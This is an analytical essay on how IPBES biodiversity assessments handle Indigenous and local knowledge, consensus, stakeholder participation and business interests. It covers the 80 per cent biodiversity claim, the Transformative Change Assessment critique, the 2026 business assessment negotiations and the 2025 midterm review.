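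The key messages of the Global Assessment's summary do not include the claim that Indigenous peoples' lands hold 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity. Their only figure of 80 per cent refers to UN development targets that the decline of nature puts at risk. In the paragraph on Indigenous lands, Díaz and colleagues write that "much of the world's terrestrial wild and domesticated biodiversity" lies in areas where Indigenous peoples and local communities traditionally live or manage the land. They grade this finding "well established" and give percentages only for land area, which can be mapped. Each finding in the summary cites the chapter sections that support it. In their *Nature* article, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues cite the Global Assessment as one of the reports that properly recognise Indigenous peoples' role in conservation.

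The history of the claim is a problem for both sides of the argument about standards of evidence. The claim seems to have first circulated in a statement by Indigenous people, and anyone who thinks outsiders should not test such statements would have had to leave it unchallenged. Yet it was about the whole planet, so no community could have checked it from its own experience. Scientists then repeated it in journals, and peer review failed to catch the error for two decades, until people who read the original sources corrected it.

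Incorrect figures can also harm the people they are meant to help. In *For decades, we've been told 80% of the world's biodiversity is found on Indigenous lands* (2024), two of the researchers report that sceptics on the sidelines of scientific and policy meetings asked why so many species were declining if Indigenous peoples looked after such a large share of them. The researchers concede that the figure may have brought Indigenous peoples some benefits, but think it could undermine their cause. They also object that citing a single number gives the impression that scientists have finished describing biodiversity and so have nothing to learn from Indigenous knowledge.

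*Nature* published the article under the headline "No basis for claim that 80% of biodiversity is found in Indigenous territories". Shankland (2024), in *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity*, accepted the research but found the headline very unhelpful. Someone who read only the headline would miss two figures in the article, both of which refer to things that researchers can map: Indigenous peoples' lands contain more than a third of the world's intact forest landscapes, and about 60 per cent of the land mammals with reliable habitat data have more than a tenth of their range there.

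## The Transformative Change Assessment and the limits of consensus

In its 2019 Global Assessment, IPBES concluded that governments could not reach their biodiversity goal of a world "living in harmony with nature" by 2050 without "transformative change", meaning a reorganisation of whole societies, including their technology, economies and values. The Plenary then commissioned an assessment of what such change involves and how it comes about, and approved its summary in Windhoek, Namibia, in December 2024. Eighteen months later, thirteen of the experts who had worked on the assessment argued in a journal article that it had left out much of the knowledge its subject required, and that this was partly due to IPBES's attachment to consensus.

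### A subject that includes ways of knowing

The team of 101 experts came from 42 countries and drew on more than 7,000 references, according to IPBES's *Thematic assessment of the underlying causes of biodiversity loss*. They had to explain how transformative change happens and what prevents it, identify practical steps towards it, and compare visions of a sustainable world, including those of Indigenous Peoples and local communities.

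IPBES's summary, *The thematic assessment report on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss* (2025), defines transformative change as "fundamental, system-wide shifts in views, structures and practices". Views are how people think and see the world, structures are how they organise and govern themselves, and practices are what they do and how they treat nature and each other. The Industrial Revolution changed all three and did nature great harm, so IPBES also requires that the change address three underlying causes of biodiversity loss: people's disconnection from and domination over nature and other people, the concentration of power and wealth, and a preference for short-term, individual and material gains. The change must also follow four principles, one of which is "pluralism and inclusion".

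In the Transformative Change Assessment, ways of knowing were part of the subject, whereas experts on the pollination assessment could disagree about whose observations to use and still agree on what they were studying. IPBES blames biodiversity loss partly on the view that nature is separate from people and consists of objects for them to use. An expert who traces that view to modern science has reason to doubt that science alone can judge the remedies, while a colleague may think that only science can determine which remedies work. Researchers in different fields also disagree about what counts as a transformation. Some look for new technology, others for new laws or a new world view.

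### A skewed literature

Esther Turnhout, who had argued against an "IPCC for biodiversity" in 2012, helped write the assessment. *Knowing and unknowing transformative change*, published by Turnhout, Bridgewater and colleagues in July 2026, examines whether the available research covered the subject fairly and whether the assessment made up for gaps in that research. It describes the gaps as "epistemic inequities", meaning that some kinds of knowledge receive far more money, space and recognition than others. Much of its evidence comes from searches that the assessment's experts made in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research in all disciplines.

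| What the experts looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Work on nature and the environment that concerns conservation, policy, management or governance | about 15% |
| Work on nature and the environment that uses concepts of nature from outside natural science | about 10% |
| Work on nature and the environment that uses concepts related to transformative change | about 5% |
| Search results on underlying causes that really addressed them | 61 of 1,600 |
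| Work on who drives transformative change that mentions Indigenous Peoples | 2.1% |
| Work on who drives transformative change that mentions local communities | 12% |
| Work on who drives transformative change that mentions business | about 30% |

Therefore, fewer than 4 per cent of the results on underlying causes actually addressed them. Many researchers use the term but discuss only direct drivers, particularly changes in land use. A paper might call cattle ranching an underlying cause of deforestation without examining who profits from the ranches or why they are legal.

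The count is good evidence that researchers use the term loosely, but a poor measure of how much anyone knows about the causes. Historians and political economists have written at length about colonialism and the concentration of wealth, usually without mentioning biodiversity. Turnhout and colleagues acknowledge that the assessment's focus on biodiversity made such work hard to find and include.

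The figure for Indigenous Peoples is low given how much of the world's land they manage or use. Wording may explain some of the gap, because a paper about the Guna or the Karen may never use the general term. But Turnhout and colleagues also found that researchers often portray Indigenous Peoples and local communities as recipients of change rather than leaders of it, and a better search would not correct that.

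An assessment team can partly compensate for a skewed literature. *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence*, an analysis of the Values Assessment's citations by people who helped write the assessment, reports that several strategies for widening the range of sources succeeded.

### One reading of each case

Experts working on the Transformative Change Assessment compiled a database of 391 initiatives that might contribute to transformative change. They recorded who took part in each one, how long it took, and what happened to nature and to people's lives. Someone familiar with each initiative also judged how transformative it was, often without discussing that judgment with the rest of the team.

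Turnhout and colleagues object that this judgement depends on the expert's theory of change and on whose account of the case the expert follows. Some team members wanted the database to state these assumptions or include competing interpretations. The final version gives one interpretation of each case and presents it as fact.

A single interpretation of a conflict can leave out the views of people involved, as one example in the summary shows. After an oil spill, fishers, scientists and officials in Galicia, in north-western Spain, created the Os Miñarzos marine reserve and used the fishers' knowledge of habitats in official decisions. IPBES reports that marine life and the fishery's earnings have increased after more than 17 years. Some fishers had contested the plan. IPBES interprets the tension as a sign that short-term material interests and disconnection from nature still needed attention,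 but it does not give the fishers' own reasons. They may have lost income, or felt that other people had decided for them.

IPBES also used the database to report that initiatives addressing more of the indirect drivers of biodiversity loss had more positive outcomes, and that chance alone would produce such a strong pattern less than once in a thousand times. That calculation assumes the records are correct. An expert who admired a project might have credited it with both tackling more drivers and bringing more benefits, which would produce the same pattern. A second reader for each case could have detected this bias, so there was a good scientific reason to record more than one reading, whatever one thinks of pluralism.

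### Dialogues for some groups only

IPBES held three workshops on Indigenous and local knowledge for the assessment. Participants discussed the assessment's framing in Bonn in 2022 and its first draft in Leticia, in the Colombian Amazon, in February 2023. The third workshop was in Agadir, Morocco. In Leticia, the organisers asked people what a good future for their communities would look like and what stood in its way. They planned to submit participants' comments on the draft to the formal review. IPBES's *Report of the second Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop* (2023) records both agreements and disagreements among participants, so IPBES already has one kind of document that can leave disagreements unresolved.

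Turnhout and colleagues consider the workshop reports helpful but the results mixed. Contributors worried that the assessment did not distinguish clearly enough between Indigenous Peoples' ways of managing land and the cosmologies, or understandings of the universe, behind them. IPBES might then include Indigenous people only when they follow traditional livelihoods and exclude, for example, an Indigenous lawyer in a city. Contributors also doubted that written reports could adequately represent oral knowledge.

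IPBES has no comparable process for other groups, such as smallholder farmers who are not Indigenous, conservation practitioners, artists, and social and youth movements. They could take part only through general stakeholder dialogues and the external review. Some of the experts proposed structured dialogues and rounds of joint learning with these groups from an early stage, in line with recommendations from an earlier review of IPBES. Turnhout and colleagues write that these proposals were strongly discouraged because they did not fit IPBES procedures, but do not name the people who objected.

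The objection had some basis. Governments had approved a procedure for Indigenous and local knowledge in 2017, but the authors had no mandate to decide which farmers' unions or youth movements to hear. A government that disliked the findings could have attacked their choice. Still, the Plenary could create such a mandate, and the present boundary is hard to defend because IPBES's category of local communities already includes some farmers who are not Indigenous. A smallholder's access to a dialogue may therefore depend on whether IPBES counts the village as a local community.

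Even fewer people could influence the summary. By custom, only the co-chairs and coordinating lead authors of an IPBES assessment write its summary, and the scoping document for this assessment made that a rule. The summary names eighteen of them and one member of the support staff. Lead authors had helped write the chapters but did not write the summary, which is the text most governments would read. A small group can negotiate more easily, but it also decides which of its colleagues' findings to leave out.

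According to Turnhout et al., colleagues also discouraged experts from discussing the assessment's limitations at length because this might undermine it. The summary does list many knowledge gaps. In it, IPBES admits that people who develop visions of the future do not involve Indigenous Peoples and local communities enough, and that researchers need to better understand the power structures behind science and policy. But IPBES presents these as general gaps in research and practice and does not discuss how they affected its own findings.

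### The argument against consensus

Turnhout and colleagues think these problems have a common source in the belief that an assessment should combine all knowledge into one objective account. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Consensus requires a single account of whatever the assessment describes.
2. Some knowledge systems deny that there is a single account, because they hold that what people find depends on who is looking and how.
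3. An assessment that works by consensus therefore excludes those knowledge systems.

Consensus does not always require a single account, since people can agree on a text that reports several. Governments did so in 2022, when they listed both the green economy and degrowth as routes to sustainability. IPBES's procedures require authors to present conflicting views that have significant support, and its confidence scale includes "unresolved" for questions on which independent studies disagree. The summary of the Transformative Change Assessment states that no single theory fully explains how transformative change happens, and describes six approaches to it.

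But the summary also shows how strong the pressure to agree can be. IPBES calls the six approaches complementary, although they can lead to different policies. Supporters of a structural approach want to change economic and political institutions, while supporters of a science and technology approach rely on inventions that society then adopts. A government with a limited budget may have to choose between them. In the eleven messages on why transformative change is necessary and possible, IPBES uses only the two grades for findings on which the evidence agrees. Any summary favours such findings, but it is surprising to see only these in a field where, as Turnhout and colleagues report, scholars disagree on what counts as transformative.

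Fewer knowledge systems reject a single account than the paper suggests. Turnhout and colleagues repeatedly group pluralist, critical, relational and Indigenous knowledge together, but people in these groups have different ideas about truth. A pluralist scholar may hold that no description of a forest is independent of the person who gives it. A political economist who blames deforestation on concentrated wealth usually thinks that this is simply true. The Karen village leader who said that a logging concession had damaged the forest at Hin Lad Nai presented this as fact, as did the Bolivian negotiators who called Mother Earth a living being. They needed IPBES to take their claims seriously, which it can do while still holding that some claims are true and others false.

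Pluralism isn't neutral either. According to *Functions and dimensions of pluralism in transformative governance for biodiversity* (2025), it requires governance to recognise and legitimise diverse ways of being and knowing, including those of non-human beings. If IPBES adopted pluralism as its theory of knowledge, it would overrule the experts who hold a different one.

Consensus also excluded less than the argument implies. Delegates in Windhoek argued heatedly over capitalism and Mother Earth (IISD, *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024*, 2024), but the summary they approved refers to the rights of Mother Earth and to an ethics of care, and links the domination of nature to colonialism, slavery and capitalism. Turnhout and colleagues would probably answer that IPBES "co-opts" such ideas, accepting them only where they fit a framework from elsewhere. They have a point, since IPBES took its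 six approaches from the academic literature and then added a table that gives Indigenous and local knowledge a role in each.

Most of their evidence, however, concerns causes other than consensus. If the experts had voted on the database, the majority's design would presumably still have won. Voting would not have widened the literature, opened the authorship of the summary or provided a mandate for more dialogues. The global scale and diplomatic formality that *Biodiversity Governance* criticised in 2015 would also have remained.

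Turnhout and colleagues go further and conclude that the assessment has, "perhaps unwittingly", promoted a key underlying cause of biodiversity loss. They argue that it separated observers from what they observe, much as the dominant world view separates people from nature. But they give no evidence that recording cases in this way leads anyone to exploit nature. Fisheries scientists separate themselves in the same way from the fish they count, often to protect them.

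### What a policymaker could do with recorded disagreement

Suppose two people with different views of change, perhaps a scientist and a local participant, had read each of the 391 cases. If they had agreed that 250 were transformative and disagreed about the other 141, IPBES could have reported both numbers. A minister could then have relied mainly on the 250 cases, and looked up why the readers disagreed about any case that resembled a policy under consideration.

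The reasons would be the most useful part because they would show whether more data could settle the disagreement. Somebody could check whether incomes had risen, but if the readers disagreed about whether higher incomes were worth the loss of a custom, the minister would need to talk to the people affected.

Recording disagreement also has drawbacks. It doubles the work of reading the cases and makes reports longer. A government could choose the interpretation it preferred, and a company facing new rules could quote a weak minority view as proof that the experts were divided. IPBES would therefore have to state who held each view and on what evidence.

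A table with two readings of a case would answer the complaint that the database hid disagreement within the team. It would not satisfy someone who denies that a case exists apart from people's accounts of it, because it still treats both as readings of the same thing. Any format that lets people compare accounts does the same, and an assessment is of little use to a policymaker who cannot compare them.

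### The critics and the co-chairs

Turnhout and her co-authors are judging a process in which they took part, and some of the rejected proposals may have been their own. They served as review editors and as authors at several levels, and two of them, Julia Leventon and Victoria Reyes-García, also co-wrote the summary. They therefore know things that outsiders do not, and they write that they do not want to undermine the assessment or its conclusions. But their article is the only evidence for much of what happened inside the team. They quote no minutes or correspondence, and they give little space to the reasons of colleagues who disagreed with them.

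When the process ended, the co-chairs described it very differently from Turnhout and colleagues. According to IISD, Arun Agrawal told delegates in Windhoek that overcoming "our professional commitments" and agreeing on a summary was itself a testimony to transformative change, and Lucas Garibaldi spoke of respect for diverse knowledge systems. Agrawal was praising the kind of agreement that Turnhout and colleagues regard as the problem. Both co-chairs spoke before the critique appeared, so they were not responding to its evidence about the database or the dialogues.

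Elena Bennett, another author of the summary, has taken a position closer to the critics'. She led a 2026 article on the future of such assessments, with Turnhout among her co-authors. According to Transformations Community's *Reimagining Global Environmental Assessments*, Bennett and her co-authors want assessments to help people work with disagreement and uncertainty as well as summarise evidence.

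### Loss at the point of synthesis

*Unpacking the task of synthesis when weaving knowledge systems for biodiversity assessments* (Tengö, Díaz-Reviriego and colleagues, May 2026) offers IPBES more practical advice. The team reviewed research on synthesis, one of the five tasks in the Multiple Evidence Base, and combined it with their experience of three IPBES assessments. They included Indigenous and non-Indigenous participants, among them Rosemary Hill, who had led the pollination chapter. They consider synthesis arguably the hardest of the five tasks and found little guidance on how to do it.

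According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How Indigenous Peoples and local communities can have a greater say*, the diversity of knowledge often disappears or becomes invisible when authors condense a large body of material into a few key messages. An assessment can therefore lose much of what people said in its workshops, even if the workshops were good. Synthesis can also preserve this diversity. *Creating Synergies between Citizen Science and Indigenous and Local Knowledge* compares synthesis to a braid because people can reach a broadly accepted account while each knowledge system remains a separate strand.

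Tengö and colleagues propose several changes:

- Authors could write *majority and minority messages*, so that a dissenting conclusion appears beside the main one.
- They could use *framing analysis*, which compares how different groups define a problem before anyone compares their answers.
- Indigenous Peoples and local communities could share control of the work through *co-governance*, with attention to their rights and to the trauma that many of them have suffered.
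- Funders could pay communities to practise their knowledge for their own purposes as well as for assessments.

SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence* says that a team can make a video, draw up a plan or hold a workshop as well as write a document, so that one perspective does not dominate.

Framing analysis looks the easiest to introduce, because authors could do it during scoping and in the first dialogue workshop. Majority and minority messages need more care. Researchers far outnumber Indigenous knowledge holders in IPBES's teams, so a simple count would make Indigenous knowledge a permanent minority view, even on questions its holders know best. A single government could also block a minority message in the summary.

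Co-governance would require governments to give up some control. So would Turnhout and colleagues' proposal to give stakeholders stronger rights in negotiating the scope and the summary. If IPBES kept consensus and extended it to stakeholders, every new party would gain a veto, including companies with an interest in weaker findings. Turnhout and colleagues therefore also want IPBES to rethink consensus in these negotiations, but do not say what should replace it.

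Tengö and her co-authors consider their advice timely for the second global assessment, which IPBES expects to present to governments in late 2028. The chapters could include minority messages without a rule change, because governments negotiate only the summary line by line.

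## The business assessment and the standing of stakeholders

Stakeholders asked for a share in IPBES's decisions long before some IPBES authors took up the idea in 2026. Governments refused in January 2015, when they adopted a stakeholder engagement strategy. That strategy still largely determines what companies, campaign groups and Indigenous organisations can do at IPBES. All three had a direct interest in the February 2026 session in Manchester, where governments approved an assessment of business.

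### The strategy of 2015

Esguerra, Beck and Lidskog (2017), in *Stakeholder Engagement in the Making*, reconstructed the negotiation of the IPBES stakeholder engagement strategy from documents and three years of attending workshops and Plenary sessions. IPBES had asked the conservation union IUCN and the International Council for Science, which had both long campaigned for its creation, to draft the strategy with other stakeholders. They sent 1,500 invitations and received 314 submissions. But governments had limited the strategy to helping carry out a work programme that they would decide themselves. The conservation group WWF asked to contribute to decisions of the Plenary and its two smaller bodies, but the draft did not include its request. China warned that full engagement would be a burden and preferred a small group of key stakeholders, while the Philippines wanted stakeholders to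 have access to all activities.

The 2013 draft defined stakeholders as groups that contribute to IPBES's work, use its results or encourage others to take part. It also included groups that the work might affect, "positively or negatively". The secretariat, the Bureau and the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel (MEP) deleted this last category before the draft went to governments in Antalya. A representative of Indigenous peoples told other stakeholders there that the word "stakeholders" did not cover these peoples. She asked the Plenary to recognise them as knowledge holders, rights holders and partners, but the final strategy contains neither "rights-holders" nor "partners".

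There was a case for deleting the category. It would have excluded almost nobody, since biodiversity policy affects nearly everyone, including a company that loses a subsidy. That argument does not explain why governments also left out "rights-holders", a much narrower term.

In Bonn in January 2015, some governments objected to a promise of "balanced representation" because they feared that stakeholders would ask for money to achieve it. Developing countries replied that Western organisations already dominated. The two sides settled on encouraging stakeholders "in their diversity" to work with IPBES. Another proposal would have let a forum of stakeholders oversee the strategy. IISD reported that delegates agreed late in the session to call it a "network" instead, which implies a weaker institution. The secretariat stayed in charge of the strategy.

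Esguerra and his co-authors conclude that governments used their control of the procedure to protect their power, and the changes in wording support this. Still, some stakeholders expressed relief when governments adopted the strategy, since they might otherwise have gone another year without one.

### What an observer can do

Two self-organised networks now represent many stakeholders. Global Issues' *Harnessing Science-Policy Collaboration* (2024) describes the Open-ended Network of IPBES Stakeholders (ONet) as a broad space for individuals and organisations, with subgroups for social scientists and young researchers, among others. Indigenous Peoples and local communities have their own network, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services. Both networks coordinate comments between sessions and make statements at the Plenary.

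They also lead working groups at Stakeholder Day, which IPBES (2026) describes as organised "by and for stakeholders". It takes place the day before the Plenary opens. Participants hear about IPBES's current work, discuss the agenda and prepare common positions. The Manchester event was the largest so far.

Stakeholders have no automatic right to attend the Plenary. Under the rules summarised in IPBES's *Stakeholder roles*, they are observers only if IPBES has admitted them. An observer can speak after the states, but needs a government to propose any change it wants to the text.

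That makes lobbying the main way to influence a summary. During the 2015 session, stakeholders met every morning to plan which delegates to approach. One morning the head of the Chinese delegation came to the meeting, and the stakeholders went through a few items halfheartedly until he left. Lobbying can succeed, as Oliveira and Baltazar show in *Bridging Knowledge and Action*. Both were observers in Manchester, where Oliveira worked with the Indigenous Forum and Brazil's delegation to get references to Indigenous Peoples and local communities into the key messages. Brazil was willing to help, but an Indigenous people whose government is hostile has to find another country to speak for it.

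Observers also need money to attend. *IPBES 12 Highlights* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Indigenous Forum complained in its opening statement about the lack of funding for Indigenous Peoples to attend, and called support for them "not charity, but an investment". At the end of the session, governments urged, but did not require, those who nominate experts and anyone else able to pay to fund more participation by Indigenous Peoples, local communities and young people.

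*Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), an external review of IPBES, included a survey with nine questions on how effectively IPBES involves non-governmental stakeholders. Depending on the question, 58 to 76 per cent of answers were favourable, which the reviewers took to mean that these stakeholders were not fully satisfied. In the same survey, 89 per cent agreed that IPBES recognises and respects Indigenous and local knowledge, so respondents seem to rate its treatment of that knowledge more highly than its involvement of stakeholders. The survey had only 195 valid responses and went to IPBES's audiences in general, so it does not isolate the views of people who feel left out.

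### The authors of the business assessment and their interests

The business assessment examines how companies affect and depend on living nature, and how they can measure both. Companies were its subject, a source of its evidence and part of its audience. IPBES's *The methodological assessment report on the impact and dependence of business* (2026), the summary that governments approved, names governments, businesses and financial organisations as the primary audience, and adds that the assessment should also be of value to civil society and to Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Its definition of business includes state-owned companies and the businesses of Indigenous Peoples and local communities. Participants in a dialogue workshop on Indigenous and local knowledge had discussed how to understand such businesses (IPBES, 2024).

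The assessment team had 79 experts from 35 countries and regions, according to Future Earth's *IPBES 12th Plenary*. None of the three co-chairs worked for a company. *The key messages of IPBES' methodological assessment of the impact and dependence* (Jones, Polasky and Rueda, 2026) gives their affiliations as UNEP's conservation monitoring centre, the University of Minnesota and the University of Los Andes in Colombia. Some chapter authors worked in the private sector. IPBES (2026) lists EY denkstatt, a sustainability consultancy, alongside universities and research institutes in the affiliations for the second chapter. The affiliations for the fourth chapter include Green Farm CO2FREE and a body that sets conservation standards, along with a larger number of universities.

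A consultant may know better than an academic which measurements a company can carry out, but may also earn more if governments advise companies to measure their effects on nature. IPBES has had a conflict-of-interest policy since 2015, and its *Deliverable 4d* page shows a standing committee on the subject. Authors must disclose their professional and financial interests. Under the policy, a conflict exists when a current interest could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Holding a strong opinion without gaining from it counts as bias, which IPBES is supposed to address by including people with other views in the team.

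The policy applies to people who lead, write or edit an assessment. It does not cover people who comment on drafts, so a company can object to a finding that would cost it money. That is defensible, because the authors do not have to accept the objection.

Funding is a harder problem. The United States' planned departure added to a shortfall that IPBES's chair, David Obura, put at 2.5 million dollars a year. In Manchester, governments invited the private sector and others to contribute. Stott and colleagues had recommended seeking such money only with clear safeguards for scientific independence. A disclosure form for authors would not provide those safeguards, because a donor can influence which topics IPBES can afford to cover and never speak to an author.

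### A faster assessment

The business assessment was the first IPBES completed on a "fast track". Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that it took a little over two years, compared with the usual four, while Future Earth says it took three. Obura told delegates in Manchester that fast-track assessments also cost half as much as standard ones.

IPBES saves some time by holding one round of external review instead of two. Reviewers still sent more than 6,000 comments, but they could not see a revised draft and object again. IPBES publishes the authors' replies only after an assessment is finished, so a reviewer whose point the authors had misunderstood would find out too late to correct them.

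Governments had an additional review of the summary in 2025. In Manchester they also decided to give themselves an extra review of the summaries and chapters of the next two fast-track assessments, on monitoring and on spatial planning. These extra reviews make up for the shorter procedure for governments, but other reviewers still have a single round.

Stott and colleagues warn that a compressed timetable may leave authors less room to exchange ideas and include diverse knowledge systems. In Manchester, one delegation complained of "inadequate integration" of Indigenous and local knowledge. The African Group objected that the examples did not reflect the realities of African businesses and that IPBES had too few African experts. Obura closed the session by calling for more use of Indigenous and local knowledge in future assessments.

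The timetable is probably only part of the explanation. The Transformative Change Assessment had the normal amount of time, but its authors made similar complaints, and the business assessment kept its dialogue workshops. Speed matters most for knowledge that nobody has recorded, and it matters more in an assessment of methods, whose authors look for tools that companies already use. Down To Earth's *When biodiversity science speaks to business, who speaks for the forest* points out that community practices that protect nature do not appear in corporate sustainability reports.

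During the negotiations, one government asked for the summary to state that methods for assessing biodiversity comprise both science and traditional knowledge. According to the approved version, companies will often need a combination of methods, "which may include scientific, Indigenous and local knowledge". A company that uses only scientific methods can therefore still claim to follow the advice.

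### Human rights and consent in the summary

Several of the longest arguments over the summary were about the people affected by business. The daily reports by Bansard and colleagues include enough of the earlier wording to compare it with the final text.

| Passage | Earlier wording or proposals | Agreed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Key message 1, on what the loss of biodiversity threatens | The economy, financial stability and human wellbeing | The same list, "with implications for human rights" |
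| Key message 2, on the conditions in which businesses operate | "not compatible with achieving a just and sustainable future" | "not always compatible with achieving a just and sustainable future" |
| Key message 4, on how much responsibility a company has | "a societal decision"; many governments preferred to refer to the scale of its impacts | Both, with a footnote on global goals and national policy and law |
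| Background message B11, on the consent of communities | "must respect" or "are required to seek"; others wanted "can seek" | "should recognize and respect" |

The dispute over human rights began on Wednesday, when one delegation asked for a statement that biodiversity loss threatens them. Others preferred to mention only human wellbeing, and the authors suggested moving the point to a background message or a table. After talks over lunch on Friday, governments accepted a reference to "implications for human rights" in the key message. This is weaker than calling biodiversity loss a threat, because implications need not be harmful, and it doesn't identify anyone as responsible. Another delegation had proposed saying that companies have a "rights-based" responsibility to act, but others opposed this, and it does not appear in the approved message.

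A second argument concerned free, prior and informed consent. Draft key message 8 noted that Indigenous Peoples and local communities do not have to share their knowledge with companies. Several governments wanted to add the principle of consent. Bansard and colleagues report that one delegate objected to extending it to local communities, because the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous Peoples distinct rights. The objection had some substance, since a principle may become easier to weaken when it covers many more groups. According to Bansard and colleagues, delegates agreed on Friday that companies' due diligence involves the consent of both groups, "in accordance with national legislation".

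The same question came up on Saturday over background message B11, which covers what companies should do at their own sites. Governments that thought "must respect" was too prescriptive wanted "can seek", which would have made consent optional. Under the authors' compromise, which Bansard and colleagues quote, companies "should recognize and respect" consent when they set up or significantly change their activities, along with the communities' rights in accordance with national legislation.

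The reference to national legislation may greatly weaken this sentence in countries whose law does not recognise Indigenous Peoples. A mining company there could argue that it has respected every right that exists in that country. Yet "should" is firmer than the standard governments had set for IPBES itself in 2017, when they committed it to seeking consent only "as appropriate".

Governments also disagreed over a sentence on the value of "citizen science", in which volunteers collect data on wildlife or pollution. Many supported it, but one delegation opposed the term because, in its view, science requires a certain level of education and skills. Applied consistently, that objection would also have excluded much of what hunters and herders contributed to the Global Assessment. After informal talks, governments agreed to recognise civil society's role in producing data and knowledge through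 "citizen-based approaches".

The authors limited what governments could add. They rejected a reference to women and girls in a passage on training programmes because the chapters did not support it, but accepted a similar reference in a passage on who is least able to absorb the damage. When a delegate questioned the figures on industrial threats to Indigenous lands, the authors kept them but added "approximately" and "nearly" because only a few studies exist. This approach keeps invented findings out of the summary, but it also means that a group missing from the literature and the chapters has little chance of being added at the end.

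After the Plenary approved the summary, the Indigenous Forum made its closing statement. It welcomed the recognition of Indigenous and local knowledge holders and their role in conservation. It called on companies to obey the rules on access and benefit-sharing, which require users of genetic resources to get permission and share what they earn, and wanted these rules to cover digital genetic data. It also encouraged more work on the Cali Fund, which gives half its money to Indigenous Peoples and local communities, and denounced the failure to recognize their right to self-determination.

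Other observers were happier. ONet had opened the week by describing IPBES as an example of inclusive science. In *Summary of Key Themes and Observations from the IPBES12 Meeting*, Groom, Kontoleon and colleagues (2026), who attended for an association of environmental economists, noted the efforts to reflect diverse world views. Economists who attend as observers mainly contribute expertise, whereas the Indigenous Forum was also listening to governments negotiate its members' rights.

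### Knowledge, rights and cooperation

There are three main reasons to admit a group to an assessment. It may have knowledge the authors need, it may have rights at stake, or others may need its cooperation to put the findings into practice. The arguments Esguerra and colleagues found in the early IPBES negotiations mostly concerned knowledge and cooperation. Supporters of engagement expected stakeholders to supply local information, feel committed to the results and help find workable solutions.

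Those arguments apply strongly to business. Companies know where their materials come from and how they make decisions, but little of this is public. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *At the interface of science and policy* (2026) repeats the assessment's finding that fewer than 1 per cent of publicly traded companies report on how important nature is to their business. Companies' cooperation matters because private finance accounted for about 4.9 trillion of the 7.3 trillion dollars that directly harmed nature in 2023. The argument from rights is much weaker. Courts protect companies' property and contracts, but a finding that a factory pollutes a river does not violate its owner's rights.

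All three reasons apply to Indigenous Peoples. They have knowledge that scientists lack, and conservation on much of the world's land depends on them. They also have rights at stake, since industrial development threatens about 60 per cent of Indigenous lands, according to the assessment. One delegate in Manchester wanted a sentence on consent to refer only to Indigenous Peoples and local communities instead of to "all stakeholders". If every stakeholder had a right of consent, so would the companies that the principle is meant to protect communities from.

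The three reasons justify different kinds of participation. People with knowledge should be able to supply evidence and correct mistakes, which workshops and reviews allow. People whose cooperation is needed should be able to explain what is feasible, but they may also use their importance to demand gentler findings. Companies did not get everything they wanted in Manchester, since the approved summary still links harmful subsidies to lobbying by "businesses and trade associations with vested interests". People with rights at stake have a claim to be heard on those rights even if they have no new evidence.

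IPBES has included Indigenous Peoples mainly as holders of knowledge. Even key message 8 recommends engaging with their knowledge because it would help businesses to "better measure and manage their impacts and dependencies". In a statement quoted in Down To Earth's *Businesses are destroying the very natural systems they depend on to survive*, co-chair Ximena Rueda likewise said that respectful collaboration can help companies manage risks and opportunities. This argument may persuade a company that has never consulted anyone, but it gives the company no reason to respect a community's refusal of a profitable project. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative, whose members observed the session, wants such engagement to be accompanied by stronger action to prevent and repair the harm companies do to these communities.

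Having rights does not entitle anyone to decide what is true, so estimates of how much Indigenous land is under threat should depend on maps and data, whoever takes part. But the choice between "must", "should" and "can" was about what companies owe to communities, which maps could not settle. Governments also had a stake in that choice, because they grant mining licences and write the national legislation to which the agreed text refers. IPBES could let the Indigenous Forum propose wording on passages about such obligations, as the European Union already can, without giving it a veto.

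## What wider participation cost and gained across the assessments

The effects of wider participation can only be inferred from how each of the six IPBES texts turned out, because none was produced both with and without it. The table compares the texts on coherence (whether a text uses one set of terms and standards), authority (whether people accept it as a basis for decisions), time, and money.

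| Case | Coherence | Authority | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual framework (2013) | One diagram with two vocabularies and no account of how they relate | Bolivia and the ecologists both accepted it | 14 months from the first workshop to adoption |
| Pollination (2016) | Little strain, with most local knowledge in one chapter | Treaty parties considered the summary; knowledge holders discussed it three years late | A workshop in Panama and a follow-up in Thailand |
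| Global Assessment (2019) | Hundreds of unlike local indicators combined into one figure | Prominent and carefully graded findings on Indigenous lands | About 3,000 sources reviewed; authors advised more time and money in future |
| Values (2022) | One typology, but no rule for choosing between conflicting values | Governments agreed that decisions give market values too much weight | Dialogue workshops from the framing stage onwards |
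| Transformative change (2024) | Six approaches described as complementary; one reading of each case | Governments approved the summary; thirteen contributors later criticised the process | Three dialogue workshops on the normal timetable |
| Business (2026) | Local knowledge optional in the advice to companies | The Indigenous Forum welcomed some of the result and denounced other parts | A little over two years and about half the usual cost |

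Governments adopted or approved all six texts, so wider participation has not yet stopped IPBES from finishing one. Putting local knowledge into a single chapter about bees strained coherence slightly, while combining observations from several continents strained it more. The last column contains few cost figures. The November 2025 external review by Stott and colleagues, the broadest evidence on how IPBES performs, describes its income and spending but does not separate out the cost of participation.

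### The midterm review and the people it asked

Twelve unpaid experts, nominated by member governments, carried out the review between March and October 2025 with help from one consultant. Several worked for environment ministries or national IPBES offices, and the IPBES secretariat helped revise their survey, so the group knew IPBES well but was not entirely independent of it.

The researchers interviewed more than 110 people, alone or in groups, sat in on meetings and read the documents. They used ChatGPT for a first sorting of the interview transcripts and checked the results against their own notes. Their online survey drew 249 responses. They discarded 54 that looked careless, such as those completed very quickly with nearly the same answer to every question, and kept 195. This lowered the average level of agreement from about 65 to 60 per cent, making the results less favourable to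 IPBES.

Of those who answered, 89 per cent agreed that IPBES is scientifically independent and credible, and the same share agreed that it respects Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK). Among these people, at least, work with ILK has not ruined IPBES's scientific reputation. The survey had no question about whether ILK had made any finding better or worse.

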